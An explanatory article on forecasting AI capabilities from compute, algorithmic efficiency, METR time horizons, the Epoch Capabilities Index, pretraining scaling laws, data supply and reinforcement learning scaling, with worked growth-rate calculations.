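# Forecasting AI capabilities from their drivers: compute, labour, training methods and how long each can keep growing

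## Extrapolating trends and the drivers behind them

A forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities is an estimate of what AI systems will be able to do by some later date. Most such forecasts now concern large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Forecasters mostly use one of two methods. Some fit a line to past results, such as test scores, and extend it. Others measure how fast each of the inputs behind those results has grown, estimate how long AI companies can keep increasing it, and use that to work out the likely results.

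The main input is compute, which means either the number of calculations used to train or run AI systems or the hardware capacity to perform them. Researchers count it in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Compute is a driver, meaning an input or method whose growth raises AI capabilities and whose growth rate researchers can measure separately.

Extending a trend in results includes the effects of causes that no one has noticed, but it assumes that whatever improved the results will keep doing so as strongly as before. A forecaster who works from drivers can test that assumption, because chips and power stations take years to build and researchers take years to train. But the same forecaster then has to estimate how much ability the extra input will add, which is hard, and can only count the drivers that exist today.

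### Four drivers and what lies beneath them

Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, published the article *Will we have AGI by 2030?* there in March 2025 and updated it in October 2026. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. He bases his forecast on what he sees as the four drivers of recent progress.

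One driver of AI capabilities is larger runs of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. With more compute, a company can train a model with more parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on more data. Another driver is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks, such as maths problems with known answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. A third is test-time compute, the compute a model uses on a single question or task. OpenAI showed that its o1 model solved more coding problems the longer it worked on them, up to 100 times the normal length. The last is the agent scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop for acting in many steps, so that it can build an app and fix the bugs instead of answering one question about the code.

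Todd treats compute and research labour as the inputs to all four drivers. A longer RL run, for example, needs chips and people to design the tasks. Separating inputs from drivers matters because one driver can substitute for another. In 2024, when many observers thought larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains, companies turned to RL and progress sped up. Todd expects researchers to keep finding such replacements, as they have every year or two, so long as compute and talent keep growing. This expectation generalises from a handful of cases, all from years in which compute grew severalfold annually, so they are poor evidence about what happens once that growth slows.

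Todd's central claim is that the two inputs cannot keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030, and that by then either AI systems will be good enough to sustain progress themselves or progress will slow.

### Growth rates and effective compute

The quantities in these forecasts multiply from year to year. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it is 16 times larger after two years and 64 times larger after three. Any such rate converts into a doubling time: a quantity that grows by a factor *g* each year doubles every 12 × log 2 / log *g* months. Fourfold growth is a doubling every six months, and threefold growth a doubling about every 7.6 months. For large increases, forecasters count orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a thousandfold rise is three of them. (Leopold Aschenbrenner built a well-known forecast in 2024 by counting them.)

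80,000 Hours combines two rates. The compute that companies use to train leading models has grown about 4x a year. Over the same period researchers have improved algorithmic efficiency, which is how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. The amount needed has fallen about tenfold every two years, so each unit of compute goes roughly 3x further every year. Multiplying the two gives growth in effective compute, defined as training compute times the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year:

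4 × 3 = 12x a year.

Growth of 12-fold a year multiplies to about 250,000-fold (12⁵) over five years. A 300,000-fold rise takes 5.1 years (log 300,000 / log 12). That rise comes from larger training runs, a factor of about 1,100, multiplied by better algorithms, a factor of about 270.

Todd uses 300,000 because he calculates that the chips that trained OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, in three months could have trained a model as good as its 2019 model GPT-2 about 300,000 times over. At the average growth of 12x a year, another increase of this size would take 5.1 years from GPT-4's release, which is why he writes that it should be possible around spring 2028. The first increase took only about four years, so growth between a single pair of models can be well above the average.

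This calculation depends on the growth rates used. In the 2026 update, Todd reports that pretraining has grown more slowly recently because companies found better uses for their chips, and he estimates that the total compute for training and running AI grows 3x a year. At 3x instead of 4x, effective compute grows 9x a year and the same rise takes 5.7 years.

Todd's figures from early 2025 break the 4x down further, into yearly growth of 2.5x from spending, 1.3x from the processing power of chips and another 1.3x from adapting chips to AI work, which multiply to 4.2x. Most of the growth in training compute therefore came from spending more money, and it can last only while someone can afford to keep increasing that spending.

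Effective compute is still a measure of input, so forecasters need a separate measure of results. No one has defined a sense in which a model with 300,000 times more effective compute is 300,000 times more capable. In the past, each tenfold increase in training compute raised scores on many tests by a fairly steady amount.

### The time horizon

Ordinary tests make poor trend lines because scores can't exceed 100%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, designed the top tier of its FrontierMath test to stay beyond the best models, but 80,000 Hours notes that it was saturated just over a year after its release. Forecasters now usually extrapolate two measures that have no fixed ceiling.

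METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced one of them in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. The procedure appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks METR pays people with, on average, about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. A model inside an agent scaffold then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the outcomes, which can be written as

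*p(t)* = 1 / (1 + (*t/h*)^*b*),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t*, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which *p* reaches 0.8. Neither number is the time the model itself takes, which is usually several times less than a human needs.

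A model's time horizons at 50% and 80% success can differ widely. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. According to METR, both horizons have grown at similar rates, so the choice of success rate mostly changes the date when models are forecast to reach a given task length. Opus 4.5's gap is 3.4 doublings, or about fourteen months if the horizon doubles every four months.

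*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates on 20 November, using a new set of tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. He takes both figures from a report in The Information, and the working week is presumably at the usual 50% success rate. At 80%, the horizon was much shorter on the older tasks. 80,000 Hours put it at about three hours as of September, while Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads METR's chart as showing four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

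The doubling time depends on which models and tasks are included in the fit. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and published the trend for both sets (METR, 2026).

| Models in the fit | Task set | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | Original | 196 days | 3.6x |
| 2023 onwards | January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9x |
| 2024 onwards | Original | 109 days | 10x |
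| 2024 onwards | January 2026 | 89 days | 17x |
| Latest report, via Faisal | November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10x |

The two fits that start in 2024 differ mainly in their tasks, yet one gives growth of 10x a year and the other 17x. If the horizon is a 40-hour working week, it must grow by a factor of 50, or 5.6 doublings, to reach a 2,000-hour working year. That would take 16 months at the 89-day rate, 20 months at the newest rate and three years at the 196-day rate.

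The data are weakest for long tasks. To put an upper bound on a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running short of them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) pointed out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take a human eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on only five of those, using estimates for the rest. It labels any value above 16 hours on that set unreliable. The November set adds much longer tasks, but timing people on week-long work is expensive, and the shortage will return as horizons grow.

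A separate dispute concerns what the tasks represent. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed too small and too biased a sample of people. Much of his case about the tasks comes from METR's own list of differences from real work: software scores every answer, no task involves other agents, and few tasks carry a penalty for a mistake. METR also says that its times fit a new hire or a contractor better than an expert who already knows the code, and that models do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the November update METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

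How much this harms a forecast depends on whether the gap between test and workplace stays constant. Using data that the companies released about their own staff's use of AI, Naam finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after he corrects for unclear tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons that forecasters infer from benchmarks are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, or about five doublings, real work would trail the benchmark by about 18 months at the current pace, but its horizon would grow at the same rate. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend. If he is right, the benchmark's growth rate does not carry over to work inside a laboratory either. His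 series covers five months at one company, which is enough to cast doubt on that rate but hardly enough to estimate a different one.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other common measure is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, it combines 37 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks vary in difficulty, Epoch can place weak and strong models on one scale, even though no single benchmark could separate all of them.

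Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose 90% faster from April 2024 than in the two years before. The technology website Tech Jacks Solutions reports the rates as about 8.2 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 after. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 154 in Epoch's analysis, with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4. If the faster rate continued from there, the best score would be near 170 in November 2026.

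Forecasters convert ECI points into time horizons because the points have no meaning in themselves. Naam reports that, among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five points corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 15.5 points a year, that is about three doublings, or one every 3.9 months, which is close to METR's own result. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because the available tests are weighted heavily towards coding and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports a clear acceleration in several measures, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

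It is harder to tell whether the index's growth has sped up again in the past year. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and found that scores on the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That estimate includes models Anthropic has not released. The AI commentator Zvi grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Naam adds that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals for part of the period. Forecasts that extend the public trend may therefore be out of date, while the faster growth measured inside Anthropic may reflect one company's recovery rather than the pace of the field.

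### Growth by rising share

The fact that results are still climbing is very little evidence of whether they will keep climbing for two more years or ten. When METR compared curves in March 2025, an exponential fitted the time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also considered a logistic curve, which climbs like an exponential and later levels off, but rejected it because no slowdown had appeared and because small differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

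Inputs can sometimes supply the missing date. Many inputs grow by taking a larger share of some total every year, and they must slow to the total's growth rate once that share can rise no further. An input equals its share times the total, so its growth factor is the share's growth factor times the total's. For example, a hypothetical company's budget doubles every year, and the company starts by spending 1% of it on a new method.

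| Year | Budget | Share for the method | Spending on the method | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | |
| 1 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 20x |
| 2 | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 20x |
| 3 | 8,000 | 100% | 8,000 | 2x |

The share can grow tenfold only twice before it reaches 100% of the budget. Someone who saw only the spending column in year 2 would see perfectly exponential growth and predict 80,000 for year 3, which is ten times the company's whole budget. Someone who knew the share would predict 8,000. Growth can therefore fall from 20x to 2x even if the method still works. Real companies also have other expenses, so their growth slows before the share reaches 100%.

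Reinforcement learning (RL) used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now uses the majority. 80,000 Hours argues that RL compute can therefore grow only about as fast as total training compute from now on. This limit matters for extrapolating recent trends, because the faster progress since 2024 roughly coincides with the shift to RL, according to Epoch AI.

Training compute has grown partly because companies have given training a larger share of all AI compute. In a note to his article, Todd estimates that spending on AI chips grew about 2x a year and their efficiency 1.6x, which together make 3.2x. Training compute grew 4x a year, so training's share must have risen by a factor of about 1.25 each year. At that rate, a share that started at one third would reach 100% within five years.

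The same calculation applies to AI chips' share of advanced chip production. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, already gives them around half of its most advanced production capacity. After one more doubling of that share, the supply of AI chips could grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. RL is a share of training compute, training is a share of all AI compute, and AI chips are a share of advanced chip production. When one of these shares reaches its limit, growth slows to the rate of the larger total, which may itself still be gaining share of something larger. Eventually growth is limited by totals that have never grown severalfold a year, such as chip factories, electricity supply and the number of people able to do AI research.

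## Scaling pretraining

A language model starts pretraining as a neural network with random parameters. Its training data is mostly text from the internet, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. A large run repeats this over trillions of tokens.

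Researchers track a training run by its loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a 10% chance would have a loss of 2.3. No model can reach a loss of zero, because the earlier tokens in a text don't fully determine the next one.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the training run. It is a regularity in past data, not a law of nature. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models of different sizes. It usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they built to test it:

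*L(N, D)* = *E* + *A/N^α* + *B/D^β*

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. *A* and *B* set how large these terms are, while *α* and *β* set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. The team estimated *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406, *B* = 411, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28.

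Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, because each parameter takes part in roughly six operations per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. With ten times the compute, a developer can therefore increase both *N* and *D* by √10, or about 3.2. Starting from Chinchilla's own size, the formula gives these losses (6e23 means 6 × 10²³):

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Fall |
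|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6e23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | |
| 6e24 | 220 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 0.072 |
| 6e25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 0.051 |
| 6e26 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.778 | 0.036 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the loss remaining above *E*, so halving that remainder takes about 100 times the compute. Developers therefore have to keep multiplying compute to keep the loss falling, since adding a fixed amount each year would soon reduce it very little. Even with multiplication, each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

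These seemingly tiny falls have accompanied large gains in what models can do. 80,000 Hours cites OpenAI's GPT-4 results, which showed a predictable relationship between training compute and performance on 23 coding problems across five orders of magnitude. The formula itself predicts only loss, so forecasters can't use it to work out which new abilities the next tenfold increase will bring.

### What made training runs larger

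Estimates of how fast training compute has grown depend on the starting year and on which models count as leading. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives 4.4x a year since 2010. For leading language models since 2020, Epoch AI gives about 5x a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x.

Training compute grows through higher spending and through chips that deliver more performance per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the cost of training is growing 3.5x a year and that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates give 5.2x a year, close to the measured rate. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth, a larger share than in Todd's older figures, which had spending growing 2.5x a year.

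Companies can use extra money to buy more chips or to run them for longer. For leading models since 2018, Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips in a training run grew 1.69x a year, the length of the run 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips contributed about 40% of the growth, longer runs a third and faster chips just over a quarter. The three rates multiply to 3.6x a year, against 4.2x for training compute, because many models lack a published figure for at least one of the three. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3x a year.

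### The limit on run length

Of the sources of growth in training compute, longer training runs have the clearest limit. Epoch AI estimates from 38 models released since 2020 that training time has grown 1.4x a year, and it expects runs longer than about nine months to be a mistake.

A company that wants the best possible model on a given date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better chips and algorithms. Epoch assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35x, which together make 4.05x. If a run lasts *T* years, its starting technology is worse by a factor of 4.05^*T*, so what it achieves is proportional to

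*T* / 4.05^*T*.

This is largest at *T* = 1 / ln 4.05 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. An 18-month run would achieve only about as much as a three-month run that finished on the same day. Faster progress makes waiting to start more valuable, so it shortens the best run.

Epoch's 90% interval for the limit on training run length is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Its central estimate for when runs will reach this limit is May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

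Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts the growth of training compute at 4.8x a year. If run length stops contributing its 1.4x, the rest is

4.8 / 1.4 = 3.4x a year.

Over three years, compute would then grow 40-fold instead of 110-fold. Epoch also estimated the slower rate directly, by calculating how much compute each model's hardware could have supplied in one year. This gave growth of 3.2x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.3x to 4.3x.

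Even 3.4x may be too high. In the same analysis, the computing power of the hardware used for leading runs grew only about 2.4x a year, which matches the product of the separate trends in chip numbers (1.69x) and chip speed (1.41x). But Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3x a year. Developers can also spread a run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5.

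The largest training runs may no longer be getting longer. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) takes 100 days as their current length, citing both GPT-4 and Grok 3, which xAI released two years later. Its median projection is that run length will grow only 13% a year, partly because competition pushes companies to release models often. If the largest runs stopped lengthening some time ago, part of the slowdown in compute growth has already happened, and forecasters who subtract it from recent growth would count it twice.

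### How much text is left

Larger runs also need more data. For a fixed amount of compute, Chinchilla's loss was lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter. If *r* stands for this ratio and *C* for compute, then *D* = *rN* and *C* = 6*ND*, which combine to

*D* = √(*rC* / 6).

A hundredfold increase in compute therefore calls for ten times as much text, so long as *r* stays the same.

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, argues that *r* has risen a long way. Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. Sparse models reach a lower loss with the same compute, but they need more tokens per active parameter. Nesov cites a January 2025 paper that found they need about three times as many as a model that uses all its parameters when one parameter in eight is active, and six times as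 many when one in 32 is. Meta had found that 40 tokens per parameter was best for a version of Llama 3 that uses all its parameters. Multiplying this by six gives 240 tokens per active parameter for a model with one parameter in 32 active.

He applies this ratio to a run of 4e27 FLOP, the amount he calculated that OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, could supply in 2026:

*D* = √(240 × 4e27 / 6) = √(1.6e29) = 4e14,

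or 400 trillion tokens, for a model with about 1.7 trillion active parameters. The same formula gives the data needed at other ratios and for larger runs. In this table 2e28 FLOP is a run that Todd projects for 2028, and 5e28 is what Nesov thinks a $140 billion training system could manage around that year.

| Tokens per active parameter | 4e27 FLOP | 2e28 FLOP | 5e28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (Chinchilla) | 115 trillion | 260 trillion | 410 trillion |
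| 120 (one in eight active) | 280 trillion | 630 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| 240 (one in 32 active) | 400 trillion | 890 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

The largest disclosed pretraining datasets that Nesov could find were those for Alibaba's Qwen 3, at 36 trillion tokens, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, at 40 trillion. He estimates that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, with no filtering for quality. Epoch AI estimates that the whole indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text and will grow by 50% by 2030.

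Developers can make up some of the difference by training on the same text several times. According to a 2023 paper that Nesov cites, up to about five passes work almost as well as the same amount of new text, and up to 15 still help somewhat. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens give 200 trillion, half of what his 2026 run would need. For the 5e28 run, he suggests 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens but doubts they would work well.

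One reader objected that the 2023 experiments used datasets of less than one trillion tokens. The reader argued that a dataset 40 times larger already contains many explanations of most ideas in different words, so further passes might stop helping much sooner. Nesov replied that the quality of the text matters too. In the same paper, training twice on the better half of a dataset beat training once on all of it, so developers could repeat their best text more often than the rest. There is little evidence for either claim at the scale of today's runs. Nesov also calculated the ratio of 240 by multiplying results from two separate studies, rather than measuring it directly.

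The forecast depends heavily on the ratio of tokens to parameters. Epoch expects the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens to be available by 2030, after allowing for quality, repetition, and images, video and audio. It calculates that this would support training runs of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP, which implies only 12 to 16 tokens per parameter. At 240 tokens per parameter, the same data would support only 4e27 to 1e31 FLOP. The low end would be no larger than the run Nesov thought possible in 2026, while the high end would still leave room for years of growth.

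In 2022 Epoch AI predicted that models would use up all high-quality text by 2024, but it later moved the date to about 2028 after changing its method and learning more about data quality. The new forecast ranges from 2025 to 2030, depending on how far developers exceed the amount of text the scaling law recommends in order to train small models that are cheaper to run. Running short of text wouldn't stop pretraining outright. A developer could repeat text more, use a less sparse model or add text written by other models, but would get a smaller improvement from each unit of compute.

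### Did pretraining stall?

Training compute for the top-ranked models grew surprisingly little after GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most of the best models of the following two and a half years used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. That is growth of at most about 1.6x a year, while compute for the largest training runs grew about 5x a year. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier.

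Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, concludes that pretraining scaling stalled. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes a shift from using more compute to train models to using more to run them. People who share this view can point to GPT-4.5, which many users found a less impressive step than GPT-4 had been. If extra pretraining compute had stopped producing worthwhile gains, a forecaster should leave larger pretraining runs out of forecasts for the next few years.

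Epoch and Todd think companies moved compute from pretraining to post-training, the later stages that include RL, because it improved models more there. Until late 2024, developers typically spent 100 times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. New methods then made tripling the small post-training budget at least as useful as tripling the large pretraining one. Epoch gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would give similar performance. A company with that option would cut back on pretraining even if the scaling law held perfectly.

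A shortage of chips also discouraged very large training runs. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips and that a 1e27 FLOP run would use at least 200,000 of them. He thought it would be irresponsible to use around half of the company's chips this way for three months when it also needed them to serve customers.

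The lukewarm response to GPT-4.5 is weak evidence that pretraining stopped working. Nesov estimates that GPT-4.5 used about 3e26 FLOP, 15 times GPT-4's 2e25. By the Chinchilla formula, that increase should remove about a third of the reducible loss. By OpenAI's convention, a full generation has meant a hundredfold increase in compute, so users were comparing the improvement from a little over half a generation, on a log scale, with the improvement from a whole one.

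Anthropic's Claude Mythos is the best evidence that larger runs still help. It scored well above trend on a combined set of benchmarks, and Todd reports that the leading explanation is a significantly larger pretraining run, though nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed this. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's results, found no reliable estimate of its compute but quotes AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that it used about 1e27 FLOP. If Greenblatt is right, Mythos used 50 times as much compute as GPT-4 did about three years earlier, or growth of around 3.6x a year. The leading models would then have mostly caught up with the older trend after a long pause.

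Ord's description fits the models companies released between 2023 and 2025, but it is a poor guide to later years. Companies neglected pretraining mainly because they could expand post-training with little extra compute. But RL now takes up most training compute, so tripling it requires nearly as much compute as tripling the whole training budget. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI doesn't publish these figures, so outsiders can't yet check the prediction.

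### How large a run could be in 2028

Todd's article gives two different figures for training compute in 2028. In a note to his projection of 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute, he puts the training run at 2e28 FLOP, about 1,000 times GPT-4's actual compute. Later he writes that companies are building clusters that could train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute that year.

The projection depends on the larger figure for raw compute. Better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 270, so with only 100 times GPT-4's raw compute, effective compute would reach 27,000 times GPT-4's. The remaining 11-fold increase would take about another year at 12x a year, moving the projected date from spring 2028 to spring 2029.

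The lower figure of 100 times GPT-4's compute looks too low. It would mean a run of 2e27 FLOP, only four times the size of xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025, which Epoch lists as the largest known run at about 5e26. Tripling compute every year from GPT-4's release, the slower rate Todd uses elsewhere, would give about 240 times GPT-4's compute by spring 2028. Reaching the higher figure of 1,000 times, or 2e28 FLOP, by then would take growth of 3.8x a year from Grok 4, which is below the historical rate but above the 3.4x that remains once runs stop getting longer. At 3.4x, the largest run would reach about 1.4e28 FLOP, or 700 times GPT-4.

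Epoch's projections from May 2025 are similar. In its median scenario, the first models trained with more than 1e28 FLOP, or 500 times the training compute of GPT-4, appear in 2028. The date moves a year earlier if investment booms and a year later if it levels off.

The planned hardware is large enough too. Jaeho Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. If Microsoft used the site for nothing else, it could train one model with 740 times GPT-4's training compute in 100 days, or 1,000 times in about four and a half months.

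But pretraining would use only part of the compute in a run this size. If RL takes half of a 2e28 run, pretraining gets 1e28, 500 times what GPT-4 used. At Nesov's ratio of 240, that half would still need about 630 trillion tokens, or 16 passes over a dataset as large as Llama 4 Scout's.

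## Scaling reinforcement learning

If RL takes half of a 2028 training run, forecasters need to estimate how much ability that half will add. They have less evidence for this than for pretraining, because companies have used RL on this scale for only about two years and publish little about it.

### Attempt, check, adjust, repeat

In RL on checkable problems, a pretrained model writes several attempts at a problem with a known answer, each with its chain of reasoning. A program checks the answers and gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, and moves on to the next problems.

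GRPO, the algorithm behind the R1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If attempt *i* has reward *r_i*, its advantage is

*A_i* = *r_i* − mean(*r*),

which GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts are correct and that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25, so before the division each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

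Problems therefore have to be hard but not too hard. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, and several said that a model should succeed at least 2–3% of the time when it starts training on a task. The need for some early success also helps explain why the method hardly worked before 2023. Until then, according to 80,000 Hours, chains of reasoning went wrong so often that models rarely reached a right answer to reinforce.

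A model's correct solutions can also be used to train the next model. For example, a developer can give a model 100,000 maths problems, keep only the solutions that pass a check and train the next model to imitate them. That model can solve harder problems, and its solutions become training examples for its successor. 80,000 Hours argues that this largely solves the shortage of text that might have stopped pretraining.

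The cycle continues only if each model solves some problems that its predecessor couldn't, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train two open models of 12 and 14 billion parameters on 48,000 maths problems. On maths tests, RL usually raised the success rate of a single attempt but lowered the number of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, so the models became more reliable on a narrower range of problems. On a planning task where the Qwen model rarely succeeded before RL, RL raised its single-attempt success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share of problems it solved at least once from 34% to 51%.

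### RL's share of training compute

In May 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI estimated how long RL compute could keep growing faster than the rest of training compute. OpenAI had shown that o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1, which it released four months before o3. OpenAI gave no absolute amounts, so he looked at R1, which scored about as well as o1. His colleague Ege Erdil had estimated that R1's RL training used 6e23 FLOP, about 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. The largest training runs at the time used over 1e26 FLOP.

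Josh You concluded that if RL compute was less than a thousandfold behind that of the largest training runs and kept growing tenfold every few months, it could catch up within about a year. Its growth would then slow to that of total training compute, about 4x a year, and progress in reasoning might slow as well. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, for example, it grows 1,000x a year. Total training compute also grows 4x a year, so the gap shrinks 250-fold a year, and a thousandfold gap would close in about 15 months.

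The amount of compute that RL started from was very uncertain. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put RL at only 3.75% of pretraining compute for R1-Zero, a sister model of R1. High benchmark scores don't show that a model used much RL compute either. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning scored well with RL that used less than 0.01% as much compute as its pretraining, because it had first learned from solutions written by OpenAI's o3-mini.

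RL compute did catch up with pretraining compute at some companies, though at different times. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its chart showed about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. That November, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had nearly reached this point. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, estimated that Google had probably spent less than 5% as much on post-training Gemini 2.5 Pro as on pretraining it. In February 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor announced in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that post-training the model had used more compute than pretraining its base model. Cursor did not give the base model's size, so its RL run may still have been small by the standards of the largest companies.

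Todd cites no company figures for his October 2026 claim that RL now takes more than half of training compute. It also matters whether he means FLOP or chip time, because RL has to generate huge numbers of attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5–20% of their peak speed in RL and 15–35% in pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, a company that splits its FLOP equally between the two spends two thirds of its chip time on RL. If it splits its chip time equally, RL gets a third of the FLOP.

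The best split may also change as models grow. In experiments on small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the ideal share of compute for RL rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. If the share kept rising by the same number of points for each tenfold increase in size, it would reach 52% at 1.7 trillion parameters. That is consistent with Todd's claim, but it extrapolates to a model 2,500 times larger than any in the data.

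### Ord's estimate of what RL adds

RL has already produced large gains. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training. Ord argues that these gains took little compute only because RL started from almost none.

He compares two graphs from OpenAI's launch of o1, which plot scores on AIME, a difficult maths competition, against compute on a logarithmic scale. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more test-time compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more RL compute. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so raising the score from 20% to 80% takes twice as many orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times more RL compute. OpenAI's later graph for o3 is consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

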